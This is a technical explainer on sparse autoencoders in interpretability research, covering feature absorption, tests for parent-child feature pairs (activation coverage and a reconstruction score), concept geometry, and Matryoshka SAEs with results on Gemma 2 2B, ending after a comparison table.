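# Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders: Learning Parent-Child Features and Testing Them Against Flat Dictionaries

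## What a flat sparse autoencoder learns, and how it loses broad features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short list of active "features". A person can name many of these features, such as one that fires on commas or one that fires on female names. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In the usual design, the features form a flat list that doesn't record relationships such as commas being a kind of punctuation, and training often fails to produce the broad feature. Hierarchical SAEs are newer designs that try to keep both broad and specific features, and some also try to link each specific feature to its parent.

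### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, which every layer adds to. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation. It may have 768 entries in a small model and several thousand in a larger one. Single entries are hard to interpret because a model seems to represent far more concepts than it has entries. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) lays out the working assumption behind SAEs, which is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap slightly so that many can fit. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. If only a few concepts are present at a time, it may be possible to recover their directions from a large enough sample of activations.

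An SAE attempts this with two equations. For an activation x:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first equation is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per feature, and multiplying a row by x gives a score for how far x points along that row. The function σ sets low scores to zero. The result is f, which has one entry per feature. A feature "fires" or is "active" when its entry is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of D is one feature's decoder vector, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the decoder vectors of the active features, each scaled by its activation (b and c are constant offsets). The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and it has many more vectors than x has entries. Dictionaries of 16,000 or 65,000 features are common, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16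 million features on GPT-4 activations.

A feature's encoder row determines when the feature fires, and its decoder vector determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two don't have to match, and most problems with broad features depend on this.

### Keeping the code sparse

Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. That alone would not give readable features, because a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of which use many features at once. So training also limits L0, the average number of features active on one input.

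The oldest method uses the ReLU function for σ, which turns negative scores into zero, and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all activations (the L1 norm). It penalizes the sum rather than the number of active features because a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this penalty. It shrinks activations that should be large, which hurts reconstruction. An SAE can also lower the penalty by halving its activations and doubling its decoder vectors, which changes nothing else, so the usual practice is to hold every decoder vector to length one. Their alternative, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a threshold for each feature. Scores below the threshold become zero, scores above it stay unchanged, and the penalty counts active features directly. Because the count has no slope with respect to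 the threshold, they estimate one from scores close to the threshold.

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at k. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however little it contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number vary by keeping the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs. After training, the SAE instead keeps scores above a fixed threshold. One of the paper's SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

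Large dictionaries can also have many dead features, which have stopped firing and so stopped learning. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of a dictionary's features die. To reduce this, they start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and add a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the leftover error. With both changes, 7% of their 16-million-feature dictionary was dead.

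Researchers usually report explained variance and downstream cross-entropy loss alongside L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) computes explained variance as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations. It equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average. Downstream cross-entropy loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x.

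Researchers often rescale the downstream loss to a "loss recovered" score, where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the original model's loss. Gao and colleagues distrust this score because zeroing an activation raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

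None of these numbers measures whether the features make sense. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would explain nothing. Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but the sparsity objective moves them somewhat towards it.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

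Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three forms the pull takes.

In feature splitting, a broad concept breaks up into narrow features. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation marks. A larger one has room for separate features for commas, periods and question marks, and can then drop the general one, because each narrow decoder vector already contains the punctuation direction. Every remaining feature may be readable, but none of them represents punctuation in general. For some purposes, though, split features are more useful than a single one. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L".

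Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad feature survives, but it fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, its counterpart did not fire on "Lily", because that name had its own feature. Anyone who looked at examples of the broad feature firing would label it "female words" and have no reason to suspect an exception.

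(The term is not quite settled. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, where "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. The sense in which the child takes over from the parent is the one Chanin and colleagues coined.)

In composition, an SAE learns one feature for two independent concepts that often occur together, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". It then uses one active feature where a faithful representation would use two. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on artificial data with two sets of two concepts, where each input combined one concept from each set. Their SAEs mostly learned the pairs, and some still did when 75% of the inputs contained only one concept. This setup is a special case because it has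 as many pairs as concepts. With larger sets, each pair becomes rare, and the researchers expected SAEs to recover the true concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) provides evidence from real models. A second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of a first, often split the first SAE's features into combinations of features from a smaller SAE.

All three get worse as dictionaries grow, because extra features give training more ways to save on active ones.

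### Absorption in numbers

Absorption is the form that matters most for hierarchies, and an example with two concepts shows why it happens. Suppose a parent concept is present in 30% of inputs and its child in 10%, always with the parent. Let their directions be orthogonal unit vectors, p for the parent and c for the child. Then 10% of inputs are p + c, 20% are p alone, and 70% contain neither.

The faithful SAE has a parent feature with encoder row p and decoder vector p, and a child feature with encoder row c and decoder vector c. The absorbed SAE changes two of these four vectors:

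| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Parent feature, encoder row | p | p − c |
| Parent feature, decoder vector | p | p |
| Child feature, encoder row | c | c |
| Child feature, decoder vector | c | p + c |
| Active features when the input is p | 1 (parent) | 1 (parent) |
| Active features when the input is p + c | 2 (both) | 1 (child) |
| Average active features | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On the input p + c, the absorbed SAE's parent score is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent feature does not fire. The child's score is c·(p + c) = 1, and its decoder vector supplies p + c. On the input p, the parent's score is 1, the child's is 0, and the output is p. Both SAEs therefore reconstruct every input exactly, with an explained variance of 1 and the same downstream loss. They differ only in sparsity. The SAE without absorption averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 active features per input, and the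 absorbed SAE averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, so sparsity favours the absorbed SAE even though its parent feature fails to fire on a third of the inputs that contain p.

Chanin and colleagues prove that a smooth path connects the two solutions, so training can move gradually from one to the other. Along this path, δ runs from 0 to 1, the parent's encoder row is p − δc, and the child's decoder vector is c + δp. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the summed activation, which an L1 penalty pushes down, is 0.4 − 0.1δ and so falls steadily at a rate equal to the child's frequency. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the child fires at √2 instead of 1 at full absorption, and the total is about 0.34, still below 0.4. TopK training has no such penalty, but when the parent feature stops firing alongside the child, another feature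 can take its place among the k active ones, which lowers the reconstruction error.

Trained SAEs do learn the absorbed solution. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data built from four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two concepts. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption on a slightly larger problem.

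Absorption was only partial when the data was less tidy. If the strength of the parent concept varied somewhat, the parent feature still fired when the child was present, but at about 0.22 instead of the correct 1. If the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at 0.67.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that these failures come from the training objective and that better training wouldn't prevent them, at least for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and no limits on its encoder. An optimal solution can't contain a "labrador" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature fires, unless the two decoder vectors are identical. In the two stable arrangements, either a feature for each breed replaces "dog", or "dog" becomes "dog, but none of the breeds that have their own feature". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting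 with a leftover category. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the optimality condition on the kind of text used in training. When the same SAE was run on French, German or computer code, some pairs did break it, and these were mostly hierarchical. The theory covers the L1 penalty but not every method of imposing sparsity.

### Finding absorption in language models

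Nobody has a list of the true concepts outside artificial data, so Chanin and colleagues chose the task of identifying a token's first letter, where the right answer is always known. The task also has a built-in hierarchy, since the word "short" always starts with S. They gave the model Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then an unfinished one, and recorded the activation on the word in question. They used these activations to train a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier, and its weight vector estimates the concept's direction. They then compared the probes with the best-matching features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, and found that no SAE did as well as the probes.

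One case shows why. In an SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and is fairly good at detecting such words, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085 does, and it fires on little else but variants of that word. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect when the S direction had first been removed from the feature's decoder vector. So the "short" feature was carrying the information that "short" begins with S.

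Their absorption rate measures how often this happens. For each letter, they first collect the main feature and any features that have split off from it. They count a feature as a split if adding it to a small classifier raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then find tokens where none of these features is active but the probe identifies the letter correctly. On those tokens, they estimate how much each active feature contributes to the correct answer, measured as the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. A token counts as absorbed if the feature that contributes most has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its contribution exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly classifies as having the letter.

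They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they had trained on two other small models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it.

The rate is probably too low, because it misses cases where several features share the absorption and cases where the main feature fires weakly instead of not at all. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text, so zeroing features on the original word has no effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) loosened all three restrictions for its benchmark suite but kept the spelling task. The standard evidence on absorption therefore concerns 26 letters and the words that begin with them, which is an unusual kind of hierarchy. A low rate also does not show that an autoencoder is good in general.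 *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) left absorption out of its audit of quality metrics because it diagnoses one specific failure.

### The repair that hierarchical SAEs attempt

It is harmless in itself for a "starts with S" feature to miss some words. Chanin and colleagues worry about uses such as detecting bias or deceptive behaviour, where a feature has to catch every case and nobody has a probe to reveal the ones it misses. A small dictionary is a poor solution because it keeps the broad features but loses the specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues note that the usual advice is to train SAEs of several sizes and evaluate each, which takes a lot of compute and still leaves the broad and specific features in separate dictionaries.

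A hierarchical SAE should represent both the parent and child features in one model. The parent feature should fire on all of its cases, including those that have a child feature of their own, so that the child's decoder vector needs to contain only what is specific to the child (c in the example, not p + c). This requires changing the training objective so that the code with 0.4 active features gets a lower loss than the one with 0.3. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, which increases the loss when a broad feature fails to fire on some of its cases.

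Some designs are also meant to record which narrow features belong under which broad ones. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) intend the hierarchy both to remedy splitting and absorption and to map how a language model organises its concepts. A dictionary can fix both problems without providing this map. Its "punctuation" feature may fire on every punctuation mark, including commas, while the dictionary records no link between "punctuation" and "comma".

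## Deciding when one feature is the parent of another

Linking a "comma" feature to a "punctuation" feature requires a rule for deciding which features belong together. Such a rule can use the inputs on which each SAE feature fires, its encoder row and its decoder vector. The usual rule uses only the firings. Cao and colleagues found that it often accepts pairs with no shared meaning, so they added a condition on the decoder vectors.

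### Activation coverage

Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a punctuation feature should fire wherever a comma feature does. Activation coverage measures how often this holds:

coverage = (inputs on which parent and child both fire) / (inputs on which the child fires)

A pair counts as parent and child if its coverage exceeds a threshold τ. Cao and colleagues don't fix τ in their definition, but several of their examples have coverage above 0.98. Coverage depends on which feature is taken as the parent. If commas make up a third of all punctuation, "punctuation" has coverage 1 as the parent of "comma", while "comma" has coverage of only 0.33 as the parent of "punctuation". Masked cosine similarity (MCS), the usual method of searching a dictionary for such pairs, builds on the same idea.

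If two features fire independently, the parent fires on the child's inputs as often as it fires anywhere else, so the expected coverage equals the parent's firing rate. A feature that fires on 20% of tokens has an expected coverage of 0.2 with every unrelated feature, and one that fires on 60% has 0.6. With a low threshold, a very frequent feature therefore looks like the parent of much of the dictionary. A rare child can also have high coverage by chance. With only three recorded firings, it has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of coverage 1 with an unrelated feature that fires on 20% of tokens.

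The problem hardly arises in artificial data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a generator in which ordinary concepts each occur in one input in 32 and a nested child occurs only with its parent. Coverage is 1 for true pairs and about 0.03 for unrelated ones, so almost any threshold separates them. Firing rates vary far more in a trained SAE, so a feature that fires often can have high coverage of an unrelated feature by chance. Dividing coverage by the parent's firing rate would correct for this, but not for the other problems below.

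Coverage also counts a feature's firings, which can differ from the occurrences of its concept. When a child feature has fully absorbed its parent, the two never fire together, so their coverage is 0. Low coverage can therefore mean that two features are unrelated or that one has absorbed the other. Under partial absorption, the parent fires much too weakly but still gets full coverage, because any activation above zero counts.

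### Unrelated pairs with perfect coverage

Cao and colleagues studied SAEs with 24,576 features trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, including their own Tree SAE, in which a child can fire only when its assigned parent does. Feature 3098 of the Tree SAE is a "PCA feature", meaning that its decoder vector closely matches the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. It fired on about 20% of the test tokens, and those tokens had no evident theme. Most of the less frequent features that a person could interpret had perfect coverage with it, so by this measure it was their parent, even though it had no discernible meaning.

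Chance would give a coverage of only 0.2 here, so the firing rate can't be the whole explanation. The SAE's design may also contribute, since any child assigned to feature 3098 has coverage 1 by construction.

The rule can fail even when the parent isn't frequent. In another Tree SAE, feature 1343 fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Three features have perfect coverage with it. Two of them, 7487 ("Monday") and 12625, are special cases of the time feature. The third, 15275, fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which feature 1343 also fires, but only weakly.

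Ignoring weak firings might remove this pair, but it would also remove a genuine parent that fires weakly because of partial absorption. The results would also depend on the cut-off, and Cao and colleagues describe coverage as extremely sensitive to such choices.

Other SAEs, which have no rule tying a child's firing to a parent's, gave mixed results. In a Matryoshka SAE, two features had coverage above 0.98 with feature 1605, but one of them represented an unrelated concept. In a TopK SAE, all five features with coverage above 0.98 with feature 451 were related to it. So high coverage is informative, but some pairs that have it are ones a person would quickly reject.

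### The reconstruction condition

The extra condition concerns what the two features add to the reconstruction. Let d* be the direction of the child concept, and let d_child and d_parent be the two decoder vectors, all of length one. The reconstruction score is

S = min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

Taking the minimum means the score is high only if both decoder vectors point towards the child concept. If the parent's vector adds nothing in that direction, the score is low, however closely the child's vector points that way.

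Suppose the concept "Monday" consists of a general time direction p and an orthogonal refinement r that separates Monday from other times. If both have length one and contribute equally, their normalised sum is d* = (p + r)/√2. A faithful SAE has decoder vector p for the parent and r for the child. Each has a dot product of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with d*, and the score is also 0.71. If a politics feature with a decoder vector orthogonal to both p and r replaces the parent, the child's dot product is still 0.71, but the parent's is 0, so the score falls to 0.

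The highest possible score for two orthogonal decoder vectors is 0.71, because the squares of their cosines with d* can't add up to more than 1. Trained SAEs come close to orthogonality. Among pairs with coverage of exactly 1, Cao and colleagues measured an average overlap |d_parent·d_child| of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. (Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03.) Comparing the two decoder vectors with each other can't distinguish a faithful parent and child from two unrelated features, because both pairs are nearly orthogonal, so the test needs a third vector, d*.

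The score also depends on the depth of the hierarchy. If a concept is the sum of three equal orthogonal parts, such as "time", "weekday" and "Monday", each part has a cosine of 0.58 with the whole. With four parts, the cosine is 0.5. A fixed cut-off would therefore be stricter for deep hierarchies than for shallow ones. In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues instead check whether both decoder vectors rank among the five best matches for d*.

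d* is not known in advance, so it is estimated with a linear probe trained to separate the tokens on which the child feature fires from all other tokens. The probe's weight vector is used as d*. The training labels come from the SAE itself, whereas Chanin and colleagues labeled the data for their first-letter probes by spelling. The probe therefore estimates the direction of whatever the child feature fires on, including tokens on which it fires by mistake.

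The condition works as intended on the failed cases. For the ten features with the highest coverage under the PCA feature, the PCA feature's decoder vector ranked only within the top 20,000 matches for the probe directions. The time feature was among the best matches for its two real children and a much worse match for the politics feature.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the two conditions agree in general. They took 100 random parents from TopK SAEs and, for each, the 20 features with the highest coverage. Pairs with higher coverage met the reconstruction condition more often. The researchers take this as a sign that real hierarchical pairs naturally meet both conditions. This assumes that pairs with higher coverage are more likely to be real, which the failures above give some reason to doubt.

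### Why the child's encoder can't replace the probe

Cao and colleagues argue in their Proposition 2 that a child's encoder row in the SAE has almost no overlap with the parent's decoder vector, even when the pair is real. If so, the row is unsuitable as d*, although it already detects the child and using it would avoid the laborious work of training a probe for every candidate child.

Write k for the small overlap d_parent·d_child. Their analysis sets the gradients of the training loss to zero and arrives at

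e_child ≈ d_child − k·d_parent

where e_child is the child's encoder row. Taking the dot product of both sides with d_parent gives k − k = 0. The encoder row corrects for the small amount that the parent already contributes in the child's direction, and this removes its overlap with the parent. With e_child in place of d*, a true parent would score about 0, the same as an unrelated feature.

The derivation shows that training can produce an encoder row with no overlap, but not that it must. It treats every input as a multiple of d*, so setting the gradients to zero fixes only each encoder row's component along d*, and many other rows would satisfy the same equations.

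The two-concept example of absorption supports the conclusion more simply. In that example, the child's encoder row was c in both the faithful and the absorbed SAE, because detecting the child requires only c, and c is orthogonal to the parent's direction p.

A linear probe can run into the same difficulty. In that example, the average input with the child is p + c, and the average input without it is 0.22p, because two in nine of those inputs contain the parent. The difference is 0.78p + c, which has a cosine of 0.61 with the parent. A probe with a heavy penalty on large weights points close to this direction. A probe that separates the two groups by the widest possible margin points exactly along c, so a true parent would again score 0. Whether a pair passes can therefore depend on how the probe is trained. In Cao and colleagues' study, the "Monday" probe kept a good part of the parent's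 direction, since the time feature was its third-best match out of 24,576 features.

### Why coverage is still necessary

The second-best match for that probe was feature 4002, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly". It appears to represent numerical prefixes (as in "monorail" and "polygon"), and "Monday" also starts with "Mon". By the reconstruction condition alone, 4002 would be a better parent for "Monday" than the time feature. Cao and colleagues conclude that both conditions are necessary. Coverage requires the parent to be general enough to include all of the child's cases, and the reconstruction condition requires it to be specific enough to share the child's meaning. The example shows that the reconstruction condition can pick the wrong parent, but they don't report 4002's coverage, so it doesn't show that the coverage condition would have corrected the mistake.

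The table compares the conditions in simple cases. It assumes that all directions are orthogonal and equally strong, and that the probe returns the normalised sum.

| Candidate parent and child | Coverage | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful parent and its child | 1 | 0.71 |
| A parent and a child that has absorbed it | 0 | 0.71 |
| "Tuesday" and "Monday", when both decoder vectors contain the time direction | 0 | 0.5 |
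| An unrelated feature that always fires with the child | 1 | 0 |

Only the faithful pair scores well on both measures. The reconstruction score doesn't detect absorption, because an absorbed child's decoder vector already points exactly along d* and the parent's still points partly along it. Coverage rejects the absorbed pair, which is correct if the aim is to find features that behave like parent and child, but misses a link if the aim is to map the concepts behind them.

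### Broad and specific concepts as directions

The worked example assumed that a specific concept's direction contains the broad concept's direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives this from how a concept vector ought to behave. The theory covers only a model's output, where the model takes the dot product of its final activation with an "unembedding" vector for each token in the vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more likely.

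They define hierarchy through sets of tokens. "Mammal" falls under "animal" if every token for a mammal is also a token for an animal. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final activation makes animal tokens more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. Adding it must also not change any concept that can vary independently of "animal", such as the language of the text. It follows that, with a suitable choice of origin, every animal token has the same dot product with the animal vector and every other token has a dot product of zero. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", adding the vector would favour dogs over cats, so it would not represent "animal" alone. The shared value also fixes the vector's length, which makes it meaningful to add and subtract concept vectors.

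Writing ℓ for a concept's vector, their central result is

ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a difference vector orthogonal to it. Adding the difference vector shifts probability from other animals to mammals. Adding the animal vector must not change the balance between mammals and other animals, so the animal vector can have no component along the difference vector. The mammal and bird vectors are similar because both contain the animal vector.

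Park and colleagues measured orthogonality after centring and whitening the unembedding vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. When they used the ordinary dot product without whitening, the orthogonality disappeared.

They tested the theory on Gemma 2B with WordNet, a database that organizes English words by "is a kind of" relationships. They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For both nouns and verbs, the cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0, but it was far from 0 with a randomly chosen parent. They also tried changing the model's output by adding the plant-to-animal direction. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words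 by only −0.06. The geometric results were largely the same in LLaMA-3-8B.

### How much the orthogonality shows

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. In one such case, Park and colleagues themselves found that the orthogonality remained after they destroyed any link to meaning by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words.

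The orthogonality comes from set inclusion. Suppose six words, such as "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", have random, mutually orthogonal vectors of squared length d. If the parent's vector is the average of all six and the child's is the average of the first three, their dot product is d/6, which is also the parent's squared length. The difference between child and parent is therefore orthogonal to the parent, even though neither set of words forms a meaningful category.

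To rule this out, they estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. This is the best evidence that the pattern reflects meaning.

This orthogonality doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, though. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. They built artificial word vectors in which only distance in the hierarchy determined how strongly two words co-occur, and ran the same test with the same 70% samples. The child-minus-parent differences were again close to orthogonal to the parent, but not exactly orthogonal even without noise.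 Their theory also predicts that broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, account for more variance than finer ones, such as birds against fish. They found this order in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. A tree of features could therefore look sensible because of word co-occurrence, even if the model doesn't reason with the hierarchy.

### Where the two accounts meet

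The "Monday" example has this geometry, with a parent vector and a difference vector of equal length. Park and colleagues argue that separate SAE features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have strongly overlapping vectors and might be hard to disentangle. They suggest representing "animal" together with the differences "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal", which is the same scheme the faithful SAE uses in the absorption example.

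Their definition of hierarchy also resembles activation coverage. If every mammal token is an animal token, an ideal animal feature has coverage 1 over an ideal mammal feature. Both criteria also allow meaningless parent-child pairs, since {dog, sandwich, running} counts as a child of any larger set that contains it.

The reconstruction condition doesn't fully exclude such pairs either. In the six-word example, the cosine between the child's average and the parent's is 0.71, as high as for the "Monday" pair. For sets of random vectors, this cosine is the square root of the ratio of the child's size to the parent's. It falls to 0.1 if the child has 50 words and the parent 5,000, so the condition is most likely to admit such pairs when the child makes up a large share of the parent's cases.

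The geometry of the output layer also supports tests on SAEs only indirectly. Cao and colleagues use the ordinary dot product on activations from inside the model, while Park and colleagues needed whitening and describe the geometry of internal layers as an open question. Park and colleagues' method is also limited to single tokens, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, address both limits with a linear map from a child's representation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one. This relationship is looser, because a linear map can connect two vectors without one containing the other.

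### Children with several parents

In WordNet, "dog" falls under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Park and colleagues use only one parent when they calculate a child's difference vector. Nava and Wyart turn WordNet into a tree before they measure distances in it, choosing parents so that each word lies as deep as possible. Neither study tests the geometry of concepts with two parents.

Coverage and the reconstruction score are each computed for one pair of features at a time, so both allow a child to have more than one parent. If "dog" were the sum of a canine direction, a domestic direction and a refinement, all equally strong and orthogonal, each parent would score 0.58. A parent and a grandparent in a three-level chain would also score 0.58 each, so the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Measuring coverage between the two candidates does, because a grandparent fires whenever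 the parent does, whereas "canine" fires on wolves without "domestic animal", and "domestic animal" fires on cats without "canine". A Tree SAE can't represent two parents, because it assigns each feature only one.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the restriction by treating a concept as a set of inputs. It takes the set of inputs on which each feature fires, and the sets on which several features fire together, and orders them by inclusion. The result is a lattice, in which one set can lie inside several others that don't contain each other, so "dog" can sit under both "canine" and "domestic animal". But inclusion means coverage of exactly 1, so the politics feature would sit under the time feature as well. Zhang and colleagues note that the lattice reflects what the SAE has learned, and not necessarily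 what the concepts mean to people.

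## Ordering features from broad to specific: nested dictionaries and matching pursuit

Coverage and the reconstruction condition can identify a parent feature only if training has produced one, and flat training often doesn't. Two kinds of SAE are designed to produce broad features by ordering them. A Matryoshka SAE orders the dictionary, and the earliest features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. A matching pursuit SAE chooses features one at a time for each input, so the order can differ between inputs.

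### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann and colleagues train a single dictionary but measure its reconstruction error at several sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the size of the full dictionary. The first m features form a "prefix" of the dictionary, and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from that prefix alone. The loss adds up the errors:

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux

The sum runs over the chosen dictionary sizes. L_aux is the term Gao and colleagues introduced to reduce dead features, and α is its weight. If the full dictionary is the only size, the loss is the same as that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The name "Matryoshka" comes from Russian nesting dolls.

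The encoder runs once per input. BatchTopK picks the active features from the whole dictionary, and each reconstruction adds the next group of features to the previous reconstruction. A feature in the first group therefore affects every term of the summed loss, while one in the last group affects only the final term. This favours early features that are useful on many inputs and lets later features specialise.

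The earlier example, in which a parent concept appears in 30% of inputs and its child in 10%, shows how nesting affects absorption. Suppose the first prefix holds only the parent feature and the second holds both.

| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| First prefix, error on the input p | 0 | 0 |
| First prefix, error on the input p + c | 1 | 2 |
| First prefix, average error | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Full dictionary, average error | 0 | 0 |
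| Average active features | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The faithful parent feature supplies p on every input that contains p, so the first prefix misses only c. The absorbed parent feature doesn't fire on p + c, so the first prefix misses both directions. Absorption still saves 0.1 active features per input, but it now adds 0.1 to the error, whereas in a flat SAE it added nothing.

This protection fails when the parent and child are in the same group, because every prefix then contains either both or neither, and absorption again carries no penalty. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. More than half the dictionary was in the last group, and about 37% of all pairs of features shared a group.

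The loss also orders features by how much error they remove, which isn't quite the same as how broad they are. Suppose the child concept were twice as strong, so that inputs containing it were p + 2c. With only the parent feature, the first prefix would have an average error of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. With an absorbed child feature that supplies p + 2c instead, the prefix would miss only the inputs with the parent alone, for an error of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the loss would favour absorption.

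Bussmann and colleagues tried fixed and random prefixes. For random prefixes, they drew new sizes for every batch from a distribution that favours short prefixes. A boundary could then fall between any two neighbouring features, although it rarely separated a particular pair. On Gemma 2 2B, the two versions performed about equally well, with random prefixes slightly worse on two tests. They chose fixed prefixes for the main experiment, partly because random ones may complicate training on several GPUs.

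### Results on artificial data and children's stories

The first test used artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree, where a child concept could occur only with its parent. Bussmann and colleagues trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with random prefixes, each with 20 features. Parent features in the flat SAE stopped firing when a child was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing, and its decoder vectors matched the true directions with only small errors.

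They then returned to the small model trained on children's stories, in which a flat SAE with 1,000 features had lost "Lily" from its "female words" feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features and the same average sparsity kept a feature that fired on female words, including the names, and also had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue". A hierarchical SAE is supposed to give this result, but this is one chosen example, so the case for the method depends more on the larger experiment.

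### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For that experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. They compared them with six flat designs trained on the same data in the same order. The clearest comparison is with BatchTopK, because the Matryoshka SAEs use the same method of selecting active features. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

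| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

So absorption fell by about 90%, while the unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%. Reducing absorption should worsen reconstruction somewhat, because absorption frees active features for other uses. When Gemma ran on the reconstructed activations, its predictions were about as good with either SAE at the larger L0 values.

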